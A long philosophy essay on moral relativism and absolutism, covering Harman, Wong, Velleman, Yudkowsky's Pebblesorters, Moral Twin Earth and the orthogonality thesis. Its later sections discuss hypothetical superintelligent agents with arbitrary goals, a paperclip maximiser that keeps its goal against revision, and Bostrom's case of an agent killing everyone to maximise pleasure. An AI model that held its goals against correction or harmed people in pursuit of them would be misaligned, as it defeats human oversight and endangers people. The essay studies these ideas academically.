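Suppose F is the agent's circumstances. Whether one should stop for a driver whose car has broken down may depend on the time of night and whether other people are around to help. Boghossian accepts many claims of this kind. But they imply absolute moral claims, namely that everyone ought to stop in circumstances of one sort and may drive on in circumstances of another. Anyone who finds absolute moral facts mysterious should find these equally mysterious.

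Suppose instead that F is a moral code. The relativist can then say that educating girls is right according to her own code and wrong according to the Taliban's. The Taliban could agree with both statements, because the statements only describe what the codes allow. In making them, the relativist does not recommend that anyone educate girls.

Boghossian, like Joyce, uses phlogiston as a comparison. Something that is phlogiston according to a theory is not a kind of phlogiston, and talk about it is talk about the theory's content. Physicists could keep the concept of simultaneity because they related it to a frame of reference in space and time, not to someone's conception of simultaneity. Boghossian concludes that anyone who makes moral judgments is committed to some absolute moral facts. In a lecture recorded by PBS Wisconsin, he says the real choice is between absolutism and nihilism, the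 view that we should give up talking about right and wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on the relativist's behalf that when members of a group say to one another that suicide is "right for us", they are telling each other what they may do, not just reporting what the group believes.

Harman could also reply that, by his definition, a moral framework applies to a person only if she has strong reasons to follow its demands. If he tells someone that an act is wrong in relation to a framework that applies to her, he implies that she has a strong reason not to do it. The Taliban's code may forbid educating girls, but it does not follow that a teacher in Kabul has any reason to obey it. Boghossian could ask whether the facts about the teacher's reasons are absolute, and Harman would probably have to say that they are, since they depend on what it is rational for her to accept.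 Boghossian thinks that everyone must recognise absolute facts about rationality, because even an argument against them is an attempt to show what it is rational to believe. If both are right, Harman needs some absolute facts about rationality, but not necessarily any about morality.

### What Harman can say about Hitler

In his 1975 paper, Harman distinguishes "inner judgments" from other moral judgments. An inner judgment is a judgment that someone ought or ought not to do something, or that it was right or wrong of him to do it, and it implies that he has reasons to act accordingly. Assuming that moral considerations could not have moved Hitler, Harman finds it odd to say that it was wrong of him to order the murder of the Jews. He can still say that Hitler was evil and that what he did was wrong, since these judgments of the man and the act do not imply that Hitler had a reason to refrain.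 Harman thinks an inner judgment could be appropriate for Stalin, who also killed on an enormous scale, if moral considerations had some influence on him, so the scale of the crime does not explain the oddity.

Harman says the same about an imaginary employee of Murder, Incorporated, whose job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. In his view, we may call the employee a loathsome criminal and set the police on him. But it would be a misuse of language to tell him that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, because that implies that our moral considerations carry some weight with him.

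Lomasky, in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, replies that the judgment that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt is pointless rather than improper. It would make no sense to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian, because a car cannot respond to any judgment about what it ought to do. But the gangster can respond to such judgments. If someone told him that he ought to kill Ortcutt, he would understand and probably agree. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should make sense too.

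Lomasky also imagines saying "He ought not to kill Ortcutt" to a follower of Kant who is horrified by murder but worries that the gangster has promised to commit one. The remark makes sense and may help the listener decide. Yet it is about the same man and act as the remark Harman thinks we cannot properly make to the gangster himself.

Lomasky is persuasive about the language, and Harman should not rely on which sentences sound odd. Harman can accept that "You ought not to kill Ortcutt" makes sense and still say that it is false, because it implies that the gangster has a reason he does not have. This reply needs only the first premise of the 1978 argument.

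In the 1975 paper, Harman also argues that inner judgments depend on an agreement, usually implicit, among people who intend to act in certain ways provided that others do too. He argues that this explains why we think it worse to harm people than to fail to help them. We think, for example, that a doctor may not cut up one healthy patient to save five others. Everyone gains from a strong rule against harm. But the rich and powerful would give more help than they received under a strong rule of mutual aid, so they and everyone else settle on a weak one.

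Lomasky answers that self-interested rich people would refuse even a weak duty to help. He also cites Christopher New, who points out that a strong, poor man has little to gain from promising not to harm a weak, rich one. Lomasky prefers to explain the difference by natural rights, which protect each person's freedom to lead his or her own life. In *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, Harman (1980) replies that relativism is compatible with natural rights and provides their only plausible foundation.

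### Tolerance and the limits on true moralities

Even if Harman cannot say that it was wrong of Hitler to act as he did, he does not owe Hitler tolerance. The call for tolerance is itself a moral claim, so a relativist cannot consistently present it as an absolute truth. She may think it true relative to some moralities, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, it may be false relative to others, and relativism does not guarantee that any society has a morality that requires tolerance.

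Relativism can still support tolerance when combined with a suitable moral principle. In 1984, the relativist David Wong proposed that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. An absolutist might accept this principle and expect to justify a great deal of interference. If relativism is true, the principle may forbid more than the absolutist expects. Suppose our morality includes a right to free speech, and another society's morality allows it to restrict the press for the good of the community. We may then have no justification for interfering that the other society has reason to accept. Wong took the principle from Kant, who was not a relativist, and the argument gives no reason for tolerance to a society that rejects the principle.

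Wong's later work limits which moralities can be true. According to the Encyclopedia, he thinks morality has two functions, to promote social cooperation and to help individuals flourish. Since most people are somewhat self-interested, any adequate morality must include some form of reciprocity, in which people return good for good. It must also make room for personal relationships such as those in families, because people need them to become effective agents with a secure sense of who they are. Many moralities meet these conditions, and Wong thinks more than one of them is true. They may share values such as individual rights and the general welfare but rank them differently.

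Wong also thinks that every adequate morality includes a value he calls accommodation. Some serious disagreements are inevitable, so people have to be willing to live peacefully with those who disagree with them, learn from them and compromise. This is a better basis for tolerance than his 1984 principle because it doesn't depend on whether a society happens to accept a Kantian idea. But it comes from the universal part of his theory, the claim that all moralities must promote cooperation, and depends little on his relativism.

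Wong also criticizes the internalist view that moral judgments imply motivating reasons, so he does not rely on Harman's first premise. He can say that a slaveholder who has no motivation to be moral is still subject to the requirements that all adequate moralities share. Wong can therefore condemn monsters more easily than Harman can, but he has to explain why the functions of morality should matter to someone who does not care whether they are served.

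J. David Velleman, a philosopher at New York University, keeps the connection between morality and reasons and tries to escape Boghossian's dilemma. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2015) defends moralities that hold only locally but rationally bind the people who live by them. His chapter *Morality Here and There* opens with a murder case among the Sherpas of Nepal. The court flogged the accused, and when he maintained his innocence, it flogged him and his accuser together. Neither changed his story. The prime minister then proposed settling the matter by throwing dice, and the accused won two throws out of three. The accuser gave him a token gift, and the case ended.

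The anthropologists Velleman quotes say the court wanted a version of events that both men could accept, because everyone had to go on living together. It was not trying to find out what had happened. Sherpas also avoid discussing other people's motives, and they control behaviour more through public shame, which people can put behind them, than through private guilt. Velleman thinks we should hesitate to say the flogging was impermissible for them, though it would be for us.

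Velleman compares morality with language to explain how a requirement can be both local and rational. In an isolated Spanish-speaking village, one ought to speak Spanish. The villagers do not have to enforce this, because anyone who speaks to them wants to be understood. He argues that action also has a built-in aim, which is to make one's behaviour one's own doing and not something that merely happens, like a reflexive cough. To pursue this aim, a person needs some conception of what it is to act. People who live together also need to make sense of one another, so they come to share a conception, while groups that never meet do not need to agree.

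In Bali in the 1960s, for example, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz found that people cared above all about acting formally and beautifully, and feared a botched performance more than guilt. Velleman thinks this conception of how to act gave the Balinese reasons that an American in the same circumstances would not have had.

This is Velleman's answer to Boghossian. An outsider who reports the Sherpas' conception of action is only describing them, but the same conception guides the Sherpas because they are already committed to acting by it. Their reasons don't just come from applying a universal moral rule to local circumstances, since the conceptions themselves differ. Velleman assumes that every agent aims to make its behaviour its own, but that aim is no more a moral demand than Harman's requirement to be rational, so Velleman's view still meets Harman's fourth condition.

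It is less clear that Velleman has explained morality. A shared conception of action helps people understand one another, but a man crippled by a court-ordered flogging may understand why the court ordered it and still object. Velleman allows that some conceptions serve mutual understanding better than others, but he does not rank them by how close they come to a true morality.

Wong and Velleman both explain why human moralities resemble one another without assuming that a single morality binds every agent. Wong appeals to human needs and to a mixture of self-interest and cooperation, and Velleman to people's need to interpret those around them. If Harman's Martians live in groups, Velleman's theory suggests that they too will have local norms that bind them as a matter of reason. Those norms could be the Martian morality that Harman's third condition requires, but they would arise from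 the Martians' need to make sense to one another and might include no rules about how to treat human beings.

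## Whether some possible mind rejects every moral argument

Harman's second premise, that some people reject moral demands without making any mistake, is hard to establish with examples of actual people. A philosopher who argues from possible minds only has to describe such a mind. Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, that for every argument, moral or otherwise, some possible mind does not accept it, however convincing it seems to us. His two reasons are the number of possible minds and the way a physical mind works.

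### Counting minds

Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, where a bit is a 0 or a 1. There are about two to the power of a trillion of them, a number with roughly 300 billion digits. The claim that all of them would accept some argument against cruelty has that many chances to be false, because a single mind that rejects the argument would refute it.

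Even ten yes-or-no design choices give 1,024 possible minds. If each has a 1% chance of rejecting a moral argument, independently of the others, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99 to the power of 1,024, or about 0.003%.

This result assumes that the minds accept or reject the argument independently. Suppose instead that all 1,024 minds assess arguments by the same process, and that this process has a 1% chance of rejecting the argument. Each mind still has a 1% chance of rejecting it, but either all of them accept it or all of them reject it, so the chance that all accept is 99%. We cannot tell from the number of minds which case is closer to the truth.

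A universal claim can also be true of infinitely many cases. Every even number above 2 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. There are infinitely many such even numbers, but none is an exception, because 2 divides them all. Some universal claims about minds are true for similar reasons. For example, no possible mind will find the largest prime number, because there isn't one.

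An absolutist who thinks that reasoning itself leads to morality believes that all reasoners share a feature that guarantees their moral agreement. Counting possible minds cannot show that she is wrong. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, which repeats the argument with a billion binary design choices, concludes only that universal claims are "much more dubious" than claims about at least one mind. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about minds, and the absolutist still has to say what the shared feature is.

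### Building a mind that refuses

Yudkowsky's second argument does not rely on probabilities:

1. A mind is a physical system, and its assent to an argument is a physical event. Suppose that a transistor in the mind puts out +3 volts when the argument persuades it.
2. The laws of physics allow a nearly identical system in which something sets that transistor to −3 volts at the same moment. Yudkowsky imagines a little gray man who climbs out of a trapdoor beneath it.
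3. The second mind hears the same argument and does not assent.
4. One can alter any mind that assents to any argument in this way, so no argument persuades every physically possible mind.

Yudkowsky says that believers in a universal argument need something that nobody built into the mind to appear and stop it from rejecting the argument. He suspects that they picture a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that inspects the mind's code and overrules the bad parts. He thinks no such core exists, because the code is the mind, and that removing all of a mind's assumptions would leave something like a rock rather than an impartial judge.

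This is convincing as a claim about physically possible minds, but it does not yet show that one mind could reject every moral argument. Similarly, every exam question may have some student who gets it wrong, even if no student gets them all wrong. We could build a mind whose transistor never puts out +3 volts, but it would accept nothing and could hardly reason. To reject just the moral arguments, a mind would need a gray man who recognised moral conclusions and interfered only with those. Such a mind is probably possible too, since people recognise moral conclusions all the time.

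The argument also leaves open whether the altered mind is rational. It may accept every premise and agree that the conclusion follows, yet still not accept the conclusion because of the man under the trapdoor. That looks like a malfunction, and an absolutist about rational agents does not claim that malfunctioning minds would agree. Even Harman's first premise does not exempt this mind from moral demands, because the premise allows a demand to apply to someone who fails to accept that demand only through irrationality.

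The absolutist will find it harder to dismiss a different alteration, in which the mind still concludes that cruelty is wrong but the gray man stops this conclusion from affecting what the mind does. This mind has no false beliefs and does not contradict itself. Foot and Kant would probably disagree about whether it is irrational, but neither needs to deny that such a mind could exist, and Yudkowsky's construction shows only that it could.

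### Minds that mathematics cannot persuade

The gray man can just as easily stop a mind from accepting arithmetic. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise asks Achilles to imagine someone who accepts "if A then B" and accepts A, but does not accept B. Achilles adds a premise that B follows from the other two. The sceptic can accept this as well and still refuse to conclude B, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end.

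Evidence also fails to persuade every possible mind. In Yudkowsky's example, someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One mind uses Laplace's rule of succession, which divides the number of red balls plus one by the number of draws plus two, and puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. Another puts it at 2/7 because it started with different assumptions about the barrel. A third might have been certain from the start that each ball had a one-in-four chance of being red, independently of the others, so it will keep answering 1/4 however many red balls it sees. All three obey Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence.

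Few people would infer that there is no fact about what is in the barrel. Nor do we think the age of the Earth is a matter of opinion because some possible creationist would resist all the evidence. So the existence of minds that no moral argument can persuade does not show that there are no moral truths. Yudkowsky himself concludes that objectivity, whatever it is, cannot depend on an argument that would compel every physically possible mind. Such minds count against the view that morality is binding because no mind can resist the case for it, but not against absolutism in Harman's sense, because an agent may have a strong reason to comply that it cannot appreciate.

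The relativist can answer that this comparison with mathematics depends on including minds that do not work. People who call a proof universally compelling do not mean that it would persuade a rock or a pocket calculator. A mind that wants to live, believes that a drink will kill it, and concludes that it should therefore drink it will not survive long. Minds that ignore logic or never learn from experience usually fail to get whatever they want. If we consider only minds that can function in a complicated world, we should expect wide agreement about basic logic and arithmetic. The same restriction does not exclude the Pebblesorters, who can plan, build and survive while caring only about heaps.

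This answer is not circular, because we can check whether a mind functions, meaning whether it gets what it wants, without asking whether it accepts the arguments we accept. A better objection is that functioning minds can be wrong about a great deal. People ignore evidence that threatens their income, and the Pebblesorters got by for centuries while wrongly approving of heaps of 91 pebbles. So functioning ensures agreement only about the parts of mathematics that a mind needs to get by.

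Perhaps only minds that can follow a proof and correct their mistakes are relevant. The Pebblesorters are such minds, since a demonstration ended their war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles. But the demonstration worked because they already cared about heaps. An absolutist needs an argument that would give them a reason to care about something else, and the comparison with mathematics does not provide one.

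### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent artificial agent might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

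Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful for almost any goal. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines an alien who offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of paperclips without special difficulty. An agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could reason about them in the same way.

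The orthogonality thesis has to be limited to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom notes that a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complex goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong writes in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent whose goal is to impress people who want it to be an idiot.

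David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an agent could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new goal. Hume's view supports Bostrom's position, but Bostrom does not depend on it. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. The agent might also be an optimisation process so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

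Philosophers and AI researchers use the name for claims of quite different strength:

- *Logical possibility*. Highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. Bostrom claims only this much, and he adds that it might be hard to give an agent the goal one wanted.
- *Physical possibility*. Such agents could exist in our universe. Armstrong defends this in the paper summarised in *Arguing orthogonality, published form*. He also argues that if humans can build artificial minds of human level, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals.
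- *No added difficulty*. In what Yudkowsky calls the strong form, it is no harder for an intelligent agent with a given goal to exist than the goal itself makes it. A goal that takes an enormous amount of computation to pursue may still be out of reach.
- *Equal likelihood*. A highly intelligent agent is about as likely to have one goal as another. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that Armstrong's wording invites this reading, although he probably meant only that few combinations are impossible.

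Even if the first three are true, intelligent agents may tend to have similar goals. Most of them might have evolved, for example, or been built by designers who wanted much the same things.

Bostrom's version is also compatible with moral absolutism. He leaves open whether some goals are irrational, because his definition of intelligence covers only the choice of means. He even allows for moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, since an agent could be a superb planner and still lack some faculty needed to comprehend such facts.

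*The domain of orthogonality* replies that moral truths of this kind would rule out a large part of the supposed range of minds. That depends on how agents come to understand morality. If they need a separate faculty for it, Bostrom is right that a brilliant planner might lack it. But if the abilities that let an agent master physics and psychology also lead it to moral truth, highly intelligent paperclip maximisers would be rare. A designer could still build one by adding a gray man to block its moral conclusions. Such an agent would therefore be logically possible, but it would take extra work to build, and the strong form denies that any extra work is needed.

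Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser does little to show that such a mind is possible. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* points out that we can also imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which it rejects. We would still expect a very intelligent agent to accept evolution, because its general ability to reason should extend to biology. The comparison is fair for beliefs, but the being that rejects evolution has a false belief, while a paperclip maximiser might have none. Treating the two as alike assumes that pursuing the wrong goal is also a mistake.

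In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes a more recent objection that does not rely on moral truth. He argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human text. He thinks any intelligence needs values to judge what is relevant. Without them, it would face what he calls the frame problem, in which the possibilities it must consider multiply beyond what any physical computer could search.

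If Heylighen is right, designers may not be able to combine any goal they like with general intelligence, which would count against the stronger forms of the thesis. This gives little support to absolutism, because the values that pick out what is relevant need not be moral. If a language model gets its values from its training text, one trained on Pebblesorter literature would presumably acquire the Pebblesorters' values about heaps.

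### Häggström's three conditions

In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a superintelligent agent, one that greatly exceeded humans in virtually every field, would also exceed them at ethics. They concluded that it would realise it should not kill everyone to make paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström asks how such an agent would come to change its goal.

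Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. As long as it is a paperclip maximiser, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. By that standard, it should nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful agent threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then agree to change because that would result in more paperclips.

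Müller and Cannon also ask why an agent built to win at Go could not come to think that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that it could consider the thought, but its conclusion would depend on what "negative utility" meant. If the phrase means winning fewer games, the statement may well be false, and a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe something false. If it means less pleasure or more suffering, the agent can agree that the statement is true without changing its plans, since it cares only about Go.

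Häggström admits that this reasoning fails if three conditions are all met:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will be compelled to act on it.

He calls these moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism, though philosophers often use the last two names for other views. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true, but does not rule it out. He also concedes that his case against Müller and Cannon is partly circular. In making it, he assumes that an agent can keep a goal like making paperclips however intelligent it becomes, which is impossible if the three conditions hold.

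Absolutists need only the first of the three conditions, together with the claim that the true morality gives every agent a strong reason to comply. They can accept that some intelligent agents never discover this morality, or discover it and ignore it. A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would therefore show that at least one of the three conditions is false, but absolutism could still be true.

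The conditions also don't guarantee that an intelligent agent would do what humans want. Bostrom has discussed the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells agents to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as they can. If it is, an agent that met all three conditions might kill everyone and turn their bodies into something that could feel more pleasure.

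Häggström credits Armstrong with a way to describe the positions in between. As an agent revises its final goal, it traces a path through the space of possible goals and may eventually settle on one. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal. If the three conditions hold, it can settle only on the goal that the true morality prescribes. But there could be a moderate number of goals on which agents settle, and the one an agent reached would depend on the goal it started with. Wong's view of human moralities is similar, since he thinks several are true but many are not.

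*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* defends something close to Häggström's three conditions. It assumes that there are moral truths and argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones. Since moral beliefs constrain goals, superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral, though an occasional highly intelligent paperclip maximiser remains possible. The step from moral beliefs to moral agents is the weakest. Believing that an act is wrong may give an agent a very good reason to avoid it, but Häggström's third condition requires that the agent actually avoid it.

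Maria Sekatskaya (2026) expresses a similar hope in *Against Coercion*. She compares morality with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove the same theorem reach the same result. She thinks that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI systems will come to share moral values.

Sekatskaya assumes the first condition for the sake of argument. She is cautious about the second because she thinks it is an open question what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them. She rejects Häggström's version of the third. In her view, recognising an obligation is very different from being compelled to fulfil it, and a free agent must be able to do wrong. Yet she concludes that an AI that was a genuine agent would depart from human values only where humans were wrong about the objective values. That conclusion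 does not follow if the AI is as free to do wrong as we are.

The analogy with mathematics has the same limitation, since a human who proves that 91 is composite will not then scatter the heap. Sekatskaya could reply that moral truths differ because they give every agent who recognises them a reason to act. That would be enough for absolutism, but an agent could still ignore that reason.

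## Whether agents with different values mean the same thing by "right"

When a Pebblesorter calls a heap of 19 pebbles "right" and a human calls an act of mercy "right", Yudkowsky thinks they mean different things. On his account, the human word refers to one particular standard, which humans happen to be built to care about, and the Pebblesorters' word refers to another, which he calls "p-right". A Pebblesorter who is unmoved by our moral arguments is therefore not mistaken about what is right, because its judgments are about what is p-right.

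### Right and p-right

Take a heap of 38 pebbles. Since 38 is 2 times 19, the heap is incorrect by the Pebblesorters' standard, but 19 is prime, so two heaps of 19 would both be correct. Suppose also that, as in the earlier example, a human stands in the way, and that the Pebblesorters can reach the heap only by killing her. Both sides can accept all of these claims:

- One p-should split the heap of 38 into two heaps of 19.
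- There is no reason why one should split it.
- One should not kill the human.
- One p-should kill her.

Each side can learn to apply the other's standard accurately without coming to care about it, so no further fact would end the fight over the human. We would still defend her because that is right, and they would still attack her because that is p-right.

Yudkowsky treats fairness the same way. *LessWrong on morality and logic* (Pigliucci, 2013) discusses Yudkowsky's example of three people who find a pie in unclaimed territory. One of them, Zaire, wants all of it. Yudkowsky says that fairness here is just the procedure of dividing the pie equally, so each person's fair share is a third. Zaire can refuse to accept this, but that doesn't change the fair share, just as a pupil can't change the answer to a sum by refusing to accept it. A standard can therefore be definite even if some possible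 minds reject every argument for following it.

Yudkowsky's standard for "right" includes the arguments that would change our minds. Nobody can write this standard down as briefly as the definition of a prime number. On his account, two people who argue about what is right are comparing estimates of what they would come to believe if they knew every empirical fact and had a million years to think. This explains how people can be wrong about morality and learn from each other.

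It also makes the account depend on human psychology. Yudkowsky hopes that people would largely agree, because human brains are built alike, but he does not claim to know this. If two people would still disagree after their million years, his account seems to imply that they meant different standards by "right" all along, and that their moral disagreement was never real.

### Whether the account is relativist

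Yudkowsky firmly denies being a relativist, because the standard he calls "right" does not change with the speaker. Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* describes a simple form of subjectivism, on which someone who calls an act wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. If she stopped disapproving of boiling babies alive, it would no longer be wrong for her. On Yudkowsky's account, boiling babies would still be wrong, and a drug that made everybody enjoy cruelty would only make us pursue something other than what is right.

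Pigliucci objects that Yudkowsky has assumed what he needs to prove. Yudkowsky says that moral judgment is logic "all the way down", but logic needs premises. Pigliucci thinks the premise that life and consciousness are better than paperclips comes from the biology of conscious social animals, not from logic or physics. Yudkowsky can agree that biology explains why humans care about this standard rather than another, and reply that our evolutionary history does not make mercy right, just as the reasons people study prime numbers do not make 19 prime. But he would then be conceding that logic alone does not lead anyone to choose one standard over another.

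Readers of Yudkowsky's essay also objected that it would read just as well if the human and Pebblesorter standards were swapped. Yudkowsky writes that we are better than the Pebblesorters because we care about sentient lives, and that they are p-better than us because they care about heaps. He accepts the symmetry but does not see it as a threat, because being p-better is not a way of being better. He says he chooses the human perspective because it is right, while a Pebblesorter would choose its own because it is p-right.

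The second objection was that morality, as non-relativists understand it, is supposed to arbitrate between groups with different interests. If "right" names only the standard that humans care about, the more powerful side wins any conflict between humans and Pebblesorters. C. S. Lewis had a related worry, which Carlsmith discusses in an essay on who should shape the values of the future. Lewis thought that without an objective law above both rulers and ruled, people with the power to choose the values of later generations would be tyrants.

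Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that human morality covers how we treat outsiders, and may well forbid us to exterminate or reprogram the Pebblesorters. But this restrains only humans. It offers the Pebblesorters nothing relevant to what they care about, so it can't arbitrate between the two sides. The objection shows that Yudkowsky's account cannot give absolutists what most of them want, though it does not show that he is wrong about what "right" means.

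Yudkowsky and his critics also use different definitions of relativism. Stojanovic's *Relativism* distinguishes a semantic definition from a metaphysical one. Semantic relativists hold that the truth value of a moral claim depends on a standard that can vary. Metaphysical relativists hold that there is no single, universally valid morality, whatever moral words mean. Yudkowsky relies on the semantic definition, because he holds that "killing her is wrong" is true whoever assesses it. His critics rely on something like the metaphysical one, because the human standard ranks above the Pebblesorters' only when judged by the human standard itself. Carlsmith similarly reads Yudkowsky's outlook as resting on moral anti-realism, the view that there is no objective morality.

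Yudkowsky's account is harder to classify under Harman's definitions. Harman says that relativism is not a theory of what people mean by their moral judgments, so Yudkowsky cannot avoid being a relativist just by explaining what "right" means. But on Yudkowsky's account a p-should is not a moral demand. If Harman's first premise is also true, the Pebblesorters are subject to no moral demands, so they cannot supply the pair that his definition of relativism requires. Yudkowsky's account would then be incompatible with absolutism about rational agents, but the Pebblesorters would not make it relativist in Harman's sense.

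### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, criticize naturalist moral realists who treat "good" and "right" like scientific terms for natural kinds, such as "water". Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are objective facts of the natural world. Horgan and Timmons's objection rests on a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, and it also threatens Yudkowsky's account.

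The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined the original Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers judge that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H<sub>2</sub>O. On a causal theory of reference, this is because a word refers to whatever has the right causal influence on how people use it. Richard Boyd, one of the realists being criticized, proposed a causal theory for moral words.

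In the version set out by Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people on Earth apply "good" to acts that maximise overall happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth apply it to acts that they can will as a universal law. The word otherwise does the same work on both planets. People use it to decide what to do, usually act on it, and resent those who ignore it. An Earthling now says that it would be good to kill one innocent person to save many, and her twin says that it would not be. The argument against the causal theory runs as follows:

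1. If the causal theory is correct, "good" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. The Earthling is then ascribing the first property to the killing, while her twin is denying that it has the second. Both could be speaking the truth.
3. But they seem to be contradicting each other.
4. So the causal theory is wrong about "good".

In Putnam's case, by contrast, nobody thinks the two planets disagree about what water is once the chemistry is known. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) presents the argument as a method that works against more than one theory. Whatever natural fact a theory says gives moral words their reference, we can imagine a society where that fact is slightly different.

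Yudkowsky openly accepts for the Pebblesorters what the second step says about the twins. This seems harmless, perhaps only because the Pebblesorters' word is so unlike ours. They care only about heaps, and few people would feel that a human who praises mercy is contradicting a Pebblesorter who praises a heap of 19. The twins weigh lives against each other and blame people who choose badly, and we find it much harder to believe that they are talking about something else. This suggests that a word means "right" partly because of its role in guiding choice and blame, which a fixed standard leaves out.

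One response, which Rubin (2014) discusses in *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth*, is to accept that the twins do not contradict each other. Philosophers who accept this must then explain why the twins seem to disagree. Väyrynen notes that philosophers dispute whether people must be talking about the same property to disagree. If the Earthling is about to kill the innocent person and her twin is trying to stop her, they are in conflict whatever their words refer to. A naturalist could add that the last "ought" before an action expresses a decision, and that decisions can conflict even when beliefs do not. This describes humans fighting Pebblesorters well, but it makes the conflict one between decisions, while realists wanted it to be about moral facts.

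Other philosophers question the thought experiment itself. Levy, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, argues that the case is underdescribed and that filling in the details makes it much less of a challenge. Jorn Sonderholm argues that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend those intuitions against him.

Väyrynen replies that critics have overlooked part of Boyd's theory. For Boyd, a word that is causally linked to a property refers to it only if its users' beliefs about the property tend to come closer to the truth over time. So Väyrynen asks what happens when the inhabitants of the two planets go on reasoning.

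Suppose first that the two planets' moral views converge, perhaps because the Earthlings come to accept limits on killing for the greater good. Then both planets were very probably talking about the same property from the start and had rival theories of it. Boyd thought this was true of past disputes over slavery and the divine right of kings. In this case, his theory fits the intuition that the twins disagree.

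Suppose instead that the two planets never converge, and that neither bias nor bad luck is to blame. If moral realism is true, people on at most one planet are on the way to the truth about goodness. The others must be failing because "good" plays a different role in their language, because they started with too many false beliefs, or because their methods are not reliable for finding out about goodness. Väyrynen argues that in each case it is no longer clear that people on both planets are talking about the same thing. Those who seem to be failing may be reasoning reliably about a different property, which he calls "quoodness". Horgan and Timmons's argument requires it to be clear that both groups are talking about the same property.

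This is a strong defence of Boyd, because it shows that his theory conflicts with the intuition only in cases where the intuition is not firm. It is less reassuring for absolutists. The Pebblesorters show no sign of converging with us, so Boyd's theory probably implies, as Yudkowsky claims, that they are not talking about moral goodness. An absolutist still has to explain why agents who keep learning more about quoodness should be guided by goodness instead.

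### Which standard to act on

Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, returns to a problem from his 2017 book. He imagines a community that uses a word, "ought\*", to guide what they do, just as we use "ought", but the two words apply to different acts. Suppose you know that you ought to do one thing and ought\* to do another, and you cannot do both. You can tell yourself that you ought to do what you ought to do, but a member of the other community can tell herself, equally truly, that she ought\* to do what she ought\* to do. If you point to a reason to go by "ought", she can point to a reason\* to go by "ought\*".

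Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase from Tristram McPherson. It resembles the symmetry that Yudkowsky's reader complained about, but Eklund adds that any normative word we might use to break the tie, such as "reason" or "better", may also have a rival.

Justin Clarke-Doane arrives at much the same problem from mathematics. Given a line and a point not on it, Euclid's geometry allows exactly one parallel through the point, while other geometries allow none or many. Clarke-Doane points out that we have different concepts of point and line, all equally satisfied, so it makes little sense to ask which geometry is true. He thinks the most defensible form of realism about many other subjects may be pluralist in the same way.

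Pluralism poses little problem for a mathematician, because she can study several geometries. But an agent who has to choose between killing and sparing someone cannot do both. Clarke-Doane therefore concludes, in *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, that even the normative facts do not settle practical questions. He presents this as a more radical version of G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore thought that someone who knows an act is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, and Clarke-Doane thinks that someone who knows she ought to do something can still ask whether to do it.

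Some will say this is impossible because, weakness of will aside, a person who sincerely judges that she ought to act has already settled whether to act. That may be true of our "ought". But a competent speaker of the other language settles it just as firmly when she judges that she "ought\*" to act, and someone who has learned both languages has to decide which one to deliberate in.

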